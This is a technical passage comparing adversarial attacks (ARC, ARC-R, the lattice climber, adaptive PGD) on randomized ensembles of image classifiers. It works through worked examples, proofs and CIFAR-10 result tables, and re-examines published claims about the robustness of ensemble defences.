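When the sampling probabilities are equal, ARC visits the members in the order in which the evaluator listed them, so the same member goes first in every round and on every image. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag introduced ARC-R, which visits the members in random order to avoid favouring any of them. On nine CIFAR-10 ensembles with equal probabilities, ARC-R lowered accuracy by about one point more than ARC did.

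ARC-R uses the same norms, linear distance estimates, formula for β and rule for accepting a step as ARC, and it needs the same amount of computation. The appendix mentions only a "randomized order loop", which could mean one order per image or a new order in every round. For a reimplementation, redrawing the order in every round is probably better, since an unlucky order then affects only that round. According to the appendix, Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC-R for all the experiments in that paper, so accuracies labelled "ARC" in its other tables probably come from ARC-R. They searched only the two closest classes at each step, which can raise the measured accuracy slightly.

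ARC-R comes with no new theorem, but shuffling a single pass does not weaken ARC's guarantees for linear members. The consistency proof covers any order. The final error is also still at least the sampling probability of the most probable member within reach, because ARC rejects a candidate that fools that member only if the current perturbation is better.

### When the order matters

In the two-member example, shuffling changes which member ARC fools but not how many. At an l2 budget of 1.2, a single pass fools only the member it visits last, so the reported accuracy is 50% in either order, although the true figure is 0%. With a step of 1.2, the neural-network version also stops fooling one member each time it fools the other, whatever order ARC-R draws.

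With three members, the order in which they are attacked can change the result. Suppose members A, B and C are equally likely, each member's boundary is 0.8 from the image, and the l2 budget is again 1.2. The weak directions of A and B are 60 degrees apart, and C's is opposite the direction midway between them. The attacker can fool A and B together but can fool C only by itself, so the true robust accuracy is 33%.

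If a single ARC pass visits A, then C, then B, it first fools A, then gives up A to fool C, then gives up C to fool B. Each exchange leaves the accuracy at 67%, so ARC accepts it. In any order that puts A and B next to each other, ARC fools both and correctly reports 33%. C comes between them in two of the six orders, so a random order gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. An evaluator who ran five passes in independent random orders and kept the strongest attack would miss the joint attack less than 0.5% of the time. With a fixed order of A, C, B, a single pass would miss it on every image with this arrangement.

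### The reverse hinge loss

ARC-R still attacks one member at a time, and each step can undo an earlier one. The lattice climber attack (LCA), which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues published in 2025, keeps a pool of members that its current perturbation fools and tries to add more members to that pool.

To fool a whole pool, the attack needs a loss that is lowest when every member in the pool is wrong. For a linear member with score f and a label y of +1 or −1, the reverse hinge loss is

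max( y f(x + δ), 0 )

This loss is zero if the member is wrong or exactly on its boundary, and otherwise grows with the member's margin. The ordinary hinge loss used in training, max(1 − y f, 0), is also convex, but an attacker would have to maximise it, and gradient methods can get stuck when maximising a convex function. Minimising the reverse version avoids this problem.

For a pool P, the attack minimises the average

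SRH(P) = (1/|P|) Σ over i in P of max( y fᵢ(x + δ), 0 )

The average is also convex, and the sampling probabilities do not appear in it.

This is the margin loss of adaptive Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, restricted to the pool, so it reaches zero only if every member of the pool is on or past its boundary. For an ensemble of m members, trying every possible group would take 2^m − 1 runs, while the lattice climber takes at most m.

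Perdomo and Singer had already used this kind of loss against several classifiers at once in 2019. They attacked five ImageNet networks on 100 images with an l2 budget of 0.8. Forty steps of PGD on the average loss over all five reduced the networks' mean accuracy to 16.2%, while an attack on their averaged logits reduced it to 26.2%. The comparison somewhat favours their loss, because the attack on averaged logits used only about five steps.

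### Building up the pool

The version for linear members and two classes works as follows:

1. Start with an empty pool and δ = 0, and list the members in order of sampling probability, highest first.
2. Add the next member to the pool.
3. Starting from the current δ, run T steps of PGD with step size η to minimise the pool's average loss.
4. If the loss reaches zero, keep the new member and the new δ. Otherwise remove the member and return to the old δ.
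5. Repeat from step 2 until every member has had a turn.

The attack does not need to retry a rejected member, because the pool can only grow, and if the attacker cannot fool a member along with a small pool, it cannot fool that member along with a larger one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare the method to algorithms that find groups of products that shoppers often buy together. If shoppers often buy three products together, they also often buy any two of them together, so those algorithms can build large groups from small ones.

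The lattice climber attack begins like ARC, with the gradient of a single member. As the pool grows, it becomes more like adaptive PGD. Unlike ARC, it never stops fooling one member in order to fool another.

### The two-member example

The lattice climber gives the correct accuracy at both budgets of the two-member example. The table uses the step settings from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' synthetic tests, which are T = 200 and η = ε/√200 for two members.

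| l2 budget | After member 1 | After trying to add member 2 | Perturbation kept | Reported accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | (0.85, 0) | near (0.71, 0.71), loss 0.09 | (0.85, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | (0.85, 0) | (0.85, 0.81), loss 0 | (0.85, 0.81) | 0% | 0% |

At budget 1.0, PGD on the pair ends at the same point where adaptive PGD got stuck. Because the loss is still positive there, the lattice climber goes back to the perturbation that fools member 1. At budget 1.2, member 1 contributes nothing to the gradient once it is wrong, so the attack moves straight up from (0.85, 0). After 19 steps, it has fooled member 2 as well.

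The result at budget 1.2 is the same if the defender draws member 1 with probability 0.9, where averaged-logits PGD and single-pass ARC both reported 10%. With an l2 budget of 2.0, the lattice climber also fools the first six members together in the earlier ensemble of eight members at right angles to one another, but fails to fool the last two as well. It therefore reports the correct figure of 25%, while single-pass ARC reported 62.5%.

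### What the theorem guarantees

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the attack is maximal, meaning that no allowed perturbation could fool both the final pool and another member. The theorem requires two classes, linear members and an lp norm with p greater than 1. It also requires suitable values of T and η. The proof shows that such values exist but gives no practical way to choose them.

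The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some perturbation fools both the final pool and a rejected member. The pool only grows, so the same perturbation would also have fooled that member and the pool as it stood when the attack considered the member. PGD would then have found such a perturbation, and the member would have joined the pool.

The published proof has two flaws, both repairable. It uses the 2025 definition of a group's common region, which excludes perturbations that fool any classifier outside the group. The regions of different groups therefore never overlap, so a perturbation for the larger group does not belong to the smaller group's region. The argument works with the 2023 definition, which allows overlap.

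The other flaw affects how many steps PGD needs. The proof treats the pool's loss as if its smallest positive value were 1/m, and concludes that any T above ε²m² is enough. The share of members still correct does have 1/m as its smallest positive value, but the reverse hinge loss can be positive and arbitrarily close to zero. At (0.79, 0.79) in the two-member example, the loss is only 0.01, yet both members are still correct. The proof relies on Perdomo and Singer's convergence theorem, which guarantees that the loss gets within any chosen distance of its minimum, but not that it reaches the minimum.

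For an l2 budget and weight vectors of length one, a short calculation gives a bound that does work. Suppose some allowed perturbation takes all k members of the pool at least γ past their boundaries. With η = γ/k, every PGD step taken while a member is still right reduces the squared distance to that perturbation by at least γ²/k². The squared distance starts at no more than 4ε², so PGD fools the whole pool after at most

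T = 4 ε² k² / γ²

steps. The theorem therefore holds, but the number of steps depends on how far the common region extends past the boundaries, which the attacker does not know. In the two-member example at budget 1.2, γ is at most 0.049 and the bound is about 9,800 steps, far more than the 19 that were needed. In less favourable cases, a thin region could take more steps than the evaluator allows, and the attack would then reject a member it could have fooled.

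### Maximal does not mean optimal

The lattice climber is optimal for two linear members if it visits them in descending order of probability and PGD converges. It fools both members if it can, and otherwise fools the more probable member that it can fool. With three or more members, an early choice can rule out the best group to fool. The example with members A, B and C shows how this differs from ARC's weakness.

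| Visiting order | Single-pass ARC | Lattice climber | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C last | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| C first | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| C between A and B | 67% | 33% | 33% |

If C comes first, it enters the pool and blocks both A and B. The result is still maximal, because no allowed perturbation fools both C and another member. ARC does better in that case because it can drop C. Visiting the members in order of probability does not always help. If C had a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, both attacks would fool C first and end at 60%, although fooling A and B together would leave only 40%.

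Trying several orders reduces this risk. An order that begins with the members of the best group always leads the linear version to that group, provided PGD converges. Running every order would then give the exact answer, but that takes 120 runs for five members and 40,320 for eight. If the best group contains three of five members, a random order has a one-in-ten chance of starting with those three. The chance of finding that group can be much higher, since other orders may also lead to it. On four five-member CIFAR-10 ensembles, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that the best of ten random orders left accuracy at most 0.38 points higher than trying all 120 did.

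### Changes for neural networks

For a neural network, the attack replaces y f with the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. The loss is still zero when the network is wrong, but it is no longer convex, so PGD may fail to find a perturbation that fools a pool even when one exists.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore changed the test in step 4. The attack now keeps a new perturbation if it strictly increases the expected error of the whole ensemble, even if the pool's loss is still positive. It then rebuilds the pool from all the members that the perturbation fools, so members can join without having had a turn, and previously fooled members can drop out. For example, suppose the pool contains two members, each with probability 0.2, and PGD finds a perturbation that fools only a third member, whose probability is 0.5. The attack accepts the perturbation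 and continues with that member alone.

This version never accepts ties, so with equal probabilities it cannot exchange one fooled member for another as ARC does. It also makes only one pass through the members, although a rejected member might be able to join later, either because the pool has changed or because PGD would start from a better point. Restarting the attack in a different order allows it to try such members again.

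As with averaged logits, members with large logits have more influence on the pool's gradient. Perdomo and Singer had passed the margin through a sigmoid function, which keeps each network's loss between 0 and 1. This stops a large margin from dominating the average, but also makes the gradient very small for confident networks.

### The cost in gradients

Computing gradients takes up most of an attack's running time. With T iterations and m members, adaptive PGD needs Tm gradients and ARC at most 4Tm. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues calculate that the lattice climber needs at most Tm(m + 1)/2, because it may run PGD on pools of one member, then two, and so on up to m.

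| Members | Adaptive PGD | ARC, at most | Lattice climber, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2T | 8T | 3T |
| 3 | 3T | 12T | 6T |
| 5 | 5T | 20T | 15T |
| 8 | 8T | 32T | 36T |

For the same T, the maximum number of gradients the lattice climber needs is lower than ARC's for ensembles of up to six members, equal at seven and higher from eight. The number it actually needs depends on how many members it can fool together. If it cannot fool any, the pool never has more than one member and the attack needs only Tm gradients, the same number as adaptive PGD.

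In their CIFAR-10 tests, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave the attacks different numbers of iterations: 50 for the lattice climber, up to 200 for ARC, and up to 500 with several restarts for adaptive PGD. For an ensemble of five members, that comes to at most 750 gradients per image for the lattice climber, 4,000 for ARC and 2,500 for each start of adaptive PGD. Extra computation therefore cannot explain a better result for the lattice climber.

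### Random linear members in 128 dimensions

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also compared the three attacks on ensembles of random linear members. They put the image at the origin of a 128-dimensional space and set the l2 budget to 1. Each member had a random weight vector of length one, and the distance from the image to its decision boundary was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution. The sampling probabilities were random but nearly equal. They generated 1,000 ensembles of each size, up to about 14 members.

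In the main test, the normal distribution had a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.2. The average error fell for every attack as the ensembles grew, but the lattice climber's was the highest at every size. The lattice climber also had the highest average error with the other distances and dimensions tested.

The size of the lattice climber's lead depended on the distances. When they had a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.05, the lattice climber was almost always optimal. Adaptive PGD also did very well with up to six members, while ARC got sharply worse as members were added. When the distances had a mean of 0.75 and a spread of 0.2, the three attacks performed more similarly.

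Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute adaptive PGD's success on small ensembles to well-aligned members. That seems unlikely, because random directions in 128 dimensions are typically within about five degrees of a right angle. A better explanation is that the boundaries were close. At a distance of 0.25, a budget of 1 is enough to fool about 16 members whose directions are at right angles, so even an attack that spreads its perturbation evenly can fool a small ensemble. ARC does worse because its attempt to fool each new member shrinks the changes that fooled the earlier ones. At a distance of 0.75, fooling two members takes a perturbation of length 1.06, which exceeds the budget, so there are few joint attacks for the lattice climber to find.

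The attacks did not get equal computation in this test. Adaptive PGD had the same number of steps as each of the lattice climber's PGD runs, but the lattice climber made one run per member. With 14 members, it could use up to 7.5 times as many gradients as adaptive PGD. The comparison with adaptive PGD is probably still sound, because more steps would not stop it from settling between boundaries. ARC made only one pass. Repeated rounds and smaller steps corrected its error in the two-member example, but the test does not show how it would have done with them here.

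## The attacks compared on the same ensembles

Comparing two attacks requires running both on the same trained networks with the same budget. Three papers do this, but none includes every attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ARC against versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner in 2022, then compared six attacks, including ARC-R, in 2023. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested the lattice climber against ARC and adaptive PGD in 2025.

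### Six attacks on nine ensembles

The 2023 comparison by Dbouk and Shanbhag covers three networks of increasing size (ResNet-20, MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18) and three training methods. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18, and the defender draws each member with equal probability. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attacks have an l-infinity budget of 8/255, except adaptive Carlini-Wagner, which has an l2 budget of 2.

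| Ensemble | ARC-R | ARC | PGD, averaged softmax | PGD, averaged losses | AFGSM | Adaptive Carlini-Wagner (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, IAT | 45.77% | 46.73% | 49.34% | 49.31% | 57.48% | 56.18% |
| ResNet-20, MRBoost-R | 46.66% | 47.74% | 49.61% | 49.65% | 59.00% | 57.88% |
| ResNet-20, BARRE | 47.35% | 48.05% | 49.75% | 49.79% | 59.53% | 58.96% |
| MobileNetV1, IAT | 49.57% | 50.68% | 52.91% | 52.94% | 62.27% | 59.55% |
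| MobileNetV1, MRBoost-R | 48.05% | 49.37% | 51.02% | 51.19% | 60.45% | 56.06% |
| MobileNetV1, BARRE | 49.91% | 51.16% | 51.94% | 52.16% | 62.60% | 59.50% |
| ResNet-18, IAT | 51.43% | 52.42% | 54.49% | 54.50% | 64.37% | 59.57% |
| ResNet-18, MRBoost-R | 51.82% | 53.19% | 54.23% | 54.51% | 64.51% | 59.86% |
| ResNet-18, BARRE | 52.13% | 53.62% | 54.07% | 54.52% | 66.39% | 60.23% |

ARC-R gives the lowest accuracy in every row and ARC the second lowest. On average, accuracy under ARC-R is 1.1 points lower than under ARC and 2.7 points lower than under PGD on averaged softmax outputs. These gaps are small but unlikely to be chance, since they have the same sign in all nine rows. The ARC-R column matches the paper's main results wherever those assume equal probabilities, which confirms that the attack labelled "ARC" in the main results is ARC-R.

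ARC-R's lead over softmax PGD depends on how the members were trained. It averages 3.3 points for IAT, 2.8 for MRBoost-R and 2.1 for BARRE. The lead is smallest for BARRE even though BARRE trains its members against adaptive PGD, which could have made them resist that attack in particular and so widened the lead.

The differences are large enough to change which training method looks best. With ResNet-18, BARRE is 0.4 points below IAT under softmax PGD but 0.7 points above it under ARC-R. The order also reverses with MobileNetV1.

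The same paper reports how robust each member is on its own, which gives a lower limit for the ensemble. A perturbation can fool a member of the ensemble only if that member is vulnerable by itself, so the ensemble's true robust accuracy cannot be lower than the average of its members' true robust accuracies. Under ARC, the five IAT ResNet-20s average 42.1% when attacked separately. If those figures are accurate, the ensemble's true robust accuracy lies between 42.1% and the 45.77% that ARC-R found. The range is wider for the BARRE ResNet-20s, whose members average 39.8%, compared with 47.35% for the ensemble. A stronger attack could therefore lower the ensemble's figure further for BARRE than for IAT. The lower limits are uncertain, because a stronger attack might also lower the members' separate figures.

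### The Carlini-Wagner column has a larger budget

The l2 budget of 2 in the last column is about four times the standard 128/255. It is also large enough to contain every perturbation available to the other five attacks, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

An attacker with an l2 budget of 2 could therefore use the perturbations that ARC-R found, which would lower the accuracy of the IAT ensemble of ResNet-20s to 45.77%. The true robust accuracy at this budget can be no higher than that, so the 56.18% that adaptive Carlini-Wagner gives for the same budget is at least 10.4 points too high.

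The same argument applies to every row. The Carlini-Wagner figure is too high by at least 8.0 points for MobileNetV1 with MRBoost-R and by at least 11.6 for ResNet-20 with BARRE, and the minimum error averages 9.5 points over all nine ensembles. The real errors are probably larger, because an l2 attacker can also change a few values by far more than 8/255, which the l-infinity attacks could not do.

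The difference in budgets gave Carlini-Wagner the easier task, but it still found worse perturbations. A likely reason is its averaged margin cost, which steers it towards perturbations that fool every member. The results therefore don't show that these ensembles resist l2 perturbations better than l-infinity ones.

This check works only because the l2 budget is so large. At the standard budgets of 128/255 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity, neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so an l-infinity result does not bound an l2 one.

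### Varying the sampling probabilities

The best evidence from a fair test of Carlini-Wagner under l2 is a 2022 experiment by Dbouk and Shanbhag on BAT pairs of ResNet-20s, with one pair trained for each norm. They attacked the l2 pair with ARC, four versions of PGD and four versions of Carlini-Wagner, all with a budget of 128/255. They used the same attacks on the l-infinity pair, except Carlini-Wagner. They varied the probability of drawing the first member, the robust one, from 0.5 to 1. Their released script for the l-infinity comparison of ARC and adaptive PGD varies this probability in steps of 0.05.

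ARC gave the lowest accuracy at every probability and under both norms, even where attacking only the first member beat all the attacks based on averages. The choice of what to average made little difference for Carlini-Wagner, as for PGD.

In the same paper, the attacks diverge quickly. When the probability of choosing the first network is 1, the ensemble is just that network. The optimal probability under adaptive PGD was about 0.9.

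| Norm | Probability of member 1 | PGD | ARC | ARC's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 62.43% | 61.13% | 1.3 |
| l2 | about 0.9 | 69.21% | 55.44% | 13.8 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 3.3 |
| l-infinity | about 0.9 | 61.10% | 40.71% | 20.4 |

Using the weak second member for one query in ten raises accuracy under adaptive PGD by 6.8 points for l2 and 15.4 points for l-infinity, but lowers it under ARC in both cases. Whether adding the second member helps therefore depends on the attack used to measure robustness, and under ARC the best choice is never to use it.

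Dbouk and Shanbhag put ARC's margin at about 20 points for probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.9, the margin is about 20 points only against adaptive PGD under l-infinity. PGD on the first member alone leaves at most about 51% accuracy under l-infinity, as calculated earlier, and by the same reasoning at most 66.2% under l2. ARC leads that simple attack by at most about 11 points under either norm.

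The experiment also left out the simple attack of targeting only the second member, which would have done well at lower probabilities. PGD fools that member on practically every picture. With equal probabilities, the attack would leave at most 50% accuracy, and about 42% under l2 if the first member kept its clean accuracy of 83.36%. The version of PGD that picks its target at random aims half its attempts at the harder member.

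ARC seems to be close to the best possible attack on these pairs. The second member has no robustness, so the lower limit on the pair's accuracy is the first member's robust accuracy multiplied by the probability of sampling that member. If we take this probability as 0.9 and use ARC's figures for the first member, the limit is 55.0% under l2, where ARC reduced accuracy to 55.44%, and 38.1% under l-infinity, where ARC reduced it to 40.71%. Lowering the l2 figure by more than half a point would require a better attack on the first member alone.

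The same calculation for the BAT pairs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet puts ARC within one percentage point of the limit under both norms. The exception among the four datasets is SVHN under l-infinity, where ARC left 52.01% accuracy and the limit is 44.1%. Some of that gap may come from a sampling probability that was not exactly 0.9, but a stronger attack might also lower the 52.01%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the number of iterations and the budget, and ARC stayed ahead throughout. On five network designs trained with BAT for CIFAR-10, its lead over adaptive PGD averaged 15.9 points under l-infinity and 8.6 under l2. These leads are much larger than those in the 2023 table because one member of each BAT pair is trivial to fool, and much of adaptive PGD's search is wasted on that member.

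### The lattice climber on 21 ensembles

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared three attacks on a much wider range of ensembles, at l-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. Most of the networks came from DVERGE's public repository, which includes ensemble members trained with ordinary training, ADP, GAL, adversarial training, DVERGE, and DVERGE plus adversarial training. Each figure for these methods, except ordinary training, is an average over three independently trained ensembles. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also used the published BARRE networks and trained two MRBoost ensembles themselves. All the networks are ResNet-20s except those in the last row.

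The number after each name is the number of members, and the lowest accuracy for each budget is in bold.

| Ensemble | PGD, 0.01 | ARC, 0.01 | Lattice climber, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 | ARC, 0.03 | Lattice climber, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 3 | 15.0% | 4.3% | **1.7%** | 0.1% | 0.2% | **0.0%** |
| Ordinary training, 5 | 12.3% | 6.1% | **2.7%** | **0.0%** | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary training, 8 | 10.6% | 7.9% | **4.6%** | **0.0%** | 0.2% | 0.1% |
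| GAL, 3 | 43.0% | 18.0% | **14.3%** | 14.5% | 5.8% | **0.9%** |
| GAL, 5 | 46.2% | 45.1% | **36.0%** | 11.5% | 9.4% | **7.1%** |
| GAL, 8 | **44.5%** | 52.4% | 50.2% | **3.9%** | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| ADP, 3 | 15.7% | **14.6%** | 15.1% | **0.4%** | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| ADP, 5 | 15.4% | 16.1% | **13.9%** | **0.2%** | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| ADP, 8 | **15.2%** | 18.4% | 15.4% | **0.3%** | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training, 3 | 68.6% | 68.3% | **65.3%** | 47.2% | 47.7% | **42.4%** |
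| Adversarial training, 5 | 69.0% | 69.1% | **65.2%** | 47.2% | 49.2% | **42.7%** |
| Adversarial training, 8 | 69.0% | 69.0% | **64.9%** | 47.5% | 50.3% | **44.3%** |
| DVERGE, 3 | 52.6% | 44.4% | **31.2%** | 39.2% | 5.8% | **1.9%** |
| DVERGE, 5 | 59.0% | 55.1% | **42.1%** | 35.3% | 10.1% | **6.0%** |
| DVERGE, 8 | 62.1% | 63.2% | **52.8%** | 31.7% | 18.4% | **15.0%** |
| DVERGE + adversarial training, 3 | 71.4% | 71.3% | **69.0%** | 44.4% | 45.2% | **41.0%** |
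| DVERGE + adversarial training, 5 | 72.8% | 73.1% | **70.2%** | 42.2% | 44.6% | **39.9%** |
| DVERGE + adversarial training, 8 | 73.2% | 73.4% | **70.9%** | 44.3% | 46.5% | **42.5%** |
| BARRE, 5 | 68.9% | 69.4% | **66.2%** | 50.6% | 49.9% | **46.1%** |
| MRBoost, 5 | 65.7% | 66.4% | **62.3%** | 46.3% | 46.7% | **41.5%** |
| MRBoost, 5 (ResNet-18) | 72.7% | 74.1% | **70.2%** | 47.1% | 51.4% | **46.5%** |

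The lattice climber gives the lowest accuracy in 33 of the 42 comparisons, although it ran the fewest iterations and used the least computation. Adaptive PGD also had random starts and five restarts. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also ran the two older attacks with fewer iterations and reported whichever setting worked best.

The comparison matters most for the nine ensembles whose members had some form of adversarial training, because only those keep appreciable robustness at 0.03. On these, the lattice climber's reported lead over ARC averages 4.9 points and is at least 3.8. Its advantage over earlier attacks is somewhat smaller, because adaptive PGD did better than ARC on eight of the nine. The lattice climber's lead over the better of the two on each ensemble averages 3.2 points and ranges from 0.6 to 4.8.

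The table does not show how much of this lead comes from building up a pool of fooled members, because the lattice climber also uses a margin loss, while adaptive PGD uses cross-entropy. Margin losses often strengthen attacks on single networks too. Running adaptive PGD on the margin loss averaged over all members would help separate the two effects.

Adaptive PGD is the strongest attack on ADP at the larger budget, for all three ensemble sizes. At 0.01, each attack is strongest for one size. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that ADP's members have well-aligned gradients, since ADP, unlike GAL, does nothing to push them apart. If so, following the average gradient works well, and attacking members in sequence gains little.

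As GAL grows from three members to eight, its accuracy at 0.03 falls from 14.5% to 3.9% under adaptive PGD but rises from 0.9% to 15.9% under the lattice climber. The researchers suggest that the eight members have different gradients close to the original image but are still vulnerable together further away, in a region that a long run of PGD on all of them eventually reaches. The lattice climber may never include enough members in its pool to get there.

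ARC tends to become weaker relative to the other attacks as ensembles grow. With adversarial training at 0.03, adaptive PGD's advantage over ARC rises from 0.5 points with three members to 2.8 with eight. Robustness appears to rise by 2.6 points between three members and eight when measured with ARC alone, but by only 0.3 and 1.9 points when measured with the other two attacks.

### Why the papers disagree about ARC and adaptive PGD

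In a 2023 paper, ARC reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of five independently trained ResNet-20s to 46.73%, against 49.31% for adaptive PGD. In a 2025 paper, adaptive PGD was the stronger attack on five adversarially trained ResNet-20s, with accuracy of 47.2% against 49.2% for ARC. The papers differ in the number of iterations, the use of restarts, the budget and the networks, any of which could have contributed to the reversal.

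The BARRE ensemble helps separate them, because both papers seem to have tested the same five networks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues downloaded the published networks, and their clean accuracy of 76.3% matches the 76.28% in the 2023 paper. The 2025 paper's budget of 0.03 is slightly smaller than 8/255 (about 0.0314). Judging by how much accuracy fell between budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, the smaller budget should raise accuracy by roughly 1.3 points.

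| Attack on BARRE, 5 members | 2023, at 0.0314 | 2023 figure adjusted to 0.03 | 2025, at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged losses | 49.79% | about 51.0% | 50.6% |
| ARC | 48.05% | about 49.4% | 49.9% |
| ARC-R | 47.35% | about 48.7% | – |
| Lattice climber | – | – | 46.1% |

After the adjustment, the two papers agree to within about half a point on both attacks, and ARC is stronger than adaptive PGD in both papers. So the extra iterations and restarts in 2025 improved adaptive PGD very little on this ensemble. The close match also makes it unlikely that the 2025 version of ARC has a serious fault.

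Differences between the networks are probably the main cause of the reversal. The adversarially trained networks of 2025 had a clean accuracy of 77.9%, four points higher than the IAT ensemble of 2023, so they came from a different training procedure. With a similar adjustment for the budget, adaptive PGD's figure is about 3.6 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, while ARC's is about a point higher. This pattern would appear if the 2025 members had more similar weak points, because the average gradient would then be a better guide. Neither paper measured how similar the members were, so this is a guess.

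Member order explains only part of the gap between ARC and adaptive PGD. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues did not run ARC-R, but random order improved the attack by at most 1.5 points on any ensemble in the 2023 table. The same gain would have brought ARC from 49.2% to 47.7%, still slightly behind adaptive PGD. For the ensemble of three, a gain of 1 point would have put ARC ahead.

ARC's step size could also matter. In 2023 it equalled the whole l-infinity budget, but the 2025 article does not report it. If it was smaller, ARC may have been at a disadvantage, though the BARRE figures suggest that any such effect was modest.

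Iterations and restarts better explain a second disagreement, over ADP. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ADP networks from the same DVERGE repository as the 2025 networks and found that ARC beat adaptive PGD at every budget they tried. In 2025, adaptive PGD was far ahead at a budget of 0.03, reducing accuracy to 0.4%, compared with 5.2% for ARC. Adaptive PGD had 20 iterations in the standard 2022 set-up, but up to 500 and five restarts in 2025.

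Results on the DVERGE networks suggest that 20 iterations were too few for ARC as well. Against three-member ensembles, ARC reduced accuracy to 14.88% in 2022 and 5.8% in 2025, even though the later budget was slightly smaller. The 2025 figure is an average over three ensembles, so some of the difference may come from the networks. In both years, ARC lowered accuracy far more than adaptive PGD did.

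### Which attack leads, by ensemble and norm

No published paper directly compares ARC-R with the lattice climber. An indirect comparison using the BARRE figures puts the lattice climber about 2.6 points ahead, which is probably more than the error in the adjustment. This is only one ensemble, but ARC-R's usual gain over ARC, about one point, is also much smaller than the lattice climber's on every adversarially trained ensemble at 0.03.

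| Kind of ensemble | Strongest attack, l-infinity | Strongest attack, l2 |
|---|---|---|
| BAT pairs | ARC; lattice climber not tested | ARC; lattice climber not tested |
| Adversarially trained members, including BARRE and MRBoost | lattice climber | ARC, by a small margin, on IAT only |
| DVERGE without adversarial training | lattice climber | not tested |
| GAL | lattice climber for three or five members, adaptive PGD for eight | not tested |
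| ADP | adaptive PGD at 0.03, no clear leader at 0.01 | not tested |

There is much less evidence for l2. Apart from the BAT pairs, it comes mainly from a 2022 experiment in which Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20s independently for l2 and attacked ensembles of increasing size. ARC was stronger than adaptive PGD at every size, but the gap was small compared with the gap for BAT. Each network alone had a robust accuracy of about 62%, so none was an easy target on which adaptive PGD could waste effort.

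ARC-R's published results are all for l-infinity. The lattice climber has been tested under l2 on random linear members, and the analysis in the first version of the paper, which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues released in 2023, assumes an l2 budget. The 2025 results on neural networks are for l-infinity only. Both attacks can run under l2 with the same basic method, but they may not keep the leads they have under l-infinity. Under l2, a change made to fool one member uses up budget that the attacker needs for the others, so the order of the members and the size of the steps could matter more. An evaluator with an l2 ensemble should therefore run ARC-R and the lattice climber alongside ARC and adaptive PGD, and keep the lowest expected accuracy for each image.

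## What happened to published defences when the attack changed

Pinot and colleagues introduced BAT in 2020 and reported that it was much more robust than adversarial training. In 2022, two research groups independently attacked it with better methods and found it less robust than a single adversarially trained network. BARRE, introduced in 2023, has held up better, although its advantage over a single network is small and depends on the attack.

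### What the 2020 paper claimed for BAT

The original experiments used wide 28-layer networks. The defender drew the first member with probability 0.8, and the attackers ran adaptive PGD and adaptive Carlini-Wagner for 100 iterations each.

| Data and defence | No attack | PGD, l-infinity 0.031 | Carlini-Wagner, l2 0.4 | l2 0.6 | l2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
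| CIFAR-10, BAT | 80% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 58% | 26% | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, BAT | 56% | 40% | 45% | 41% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, BAT appeared to gain 13 points of accuracy under PGD and 18 under Carlini-Wagner at the largest l2 budget, while losing 3 points on clean images.

Some of the 13 points came from the choice of first member. According to the paper's supplement, the first member of the winning pair scored 46% under attack by itself, four points above the single network in the table. Pinot and colleagues had picked it for its accuracy under attack, whereas the baseline matches a network picked for its clean accuracy. A pair built on that network scored 52%. Adding a second member therefore raised accuracy under attack by only nine or ten points, even when measured with the original attack.

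Doubling the l2 budget from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the single network's accuracy by 25 points but BAT's by only 7, which the paper presents as a strength of the defence. The same pattern could appear if the attack used the larger budget poorly. The Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over the two members, which can lead it to larger changes that fool both. If a change exceeded the budget, the evaluators restored the clean image, which the pair classified correctly about 80% of the time.

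### Two re-evaluations in 2022

PGD on averaged softmax outputs reduced the accuracy of the BAT pair trained by Zhang and colleagues to 37.37%, below the 45.08% of a single adversarially trained network. The single network was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 80.29% against 79.08%.

Their paper does not give the sampling probabilities. If these were the original 0.8 and 0.2, and the first member's robust accuracy was also 45.08%, no attack could reduce the pair's accuracy below 0.8 × 45.08%, or 36.1%. On those assumptions, the softmax attack caused nearly all the errors that any attack could.

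Dbouk and Shanbhag retrained BAT on four datasets and five network designs. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for the sampling probability that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD. The first classifier's probability was always about 0.9. They then ran ARC on the same pair with the same probabilities. The l-infinity budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet, and the l2 budget was 128/255.

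| Data and network | Single, PGD, l-infinity | BAT, PGD, l-infinity | BAT, ARC, l-infinity | Single, PGD, l2 | BAT, PGD, l2 | BAT, ARC, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% | 62.43% | 69.21% | 55.44% |
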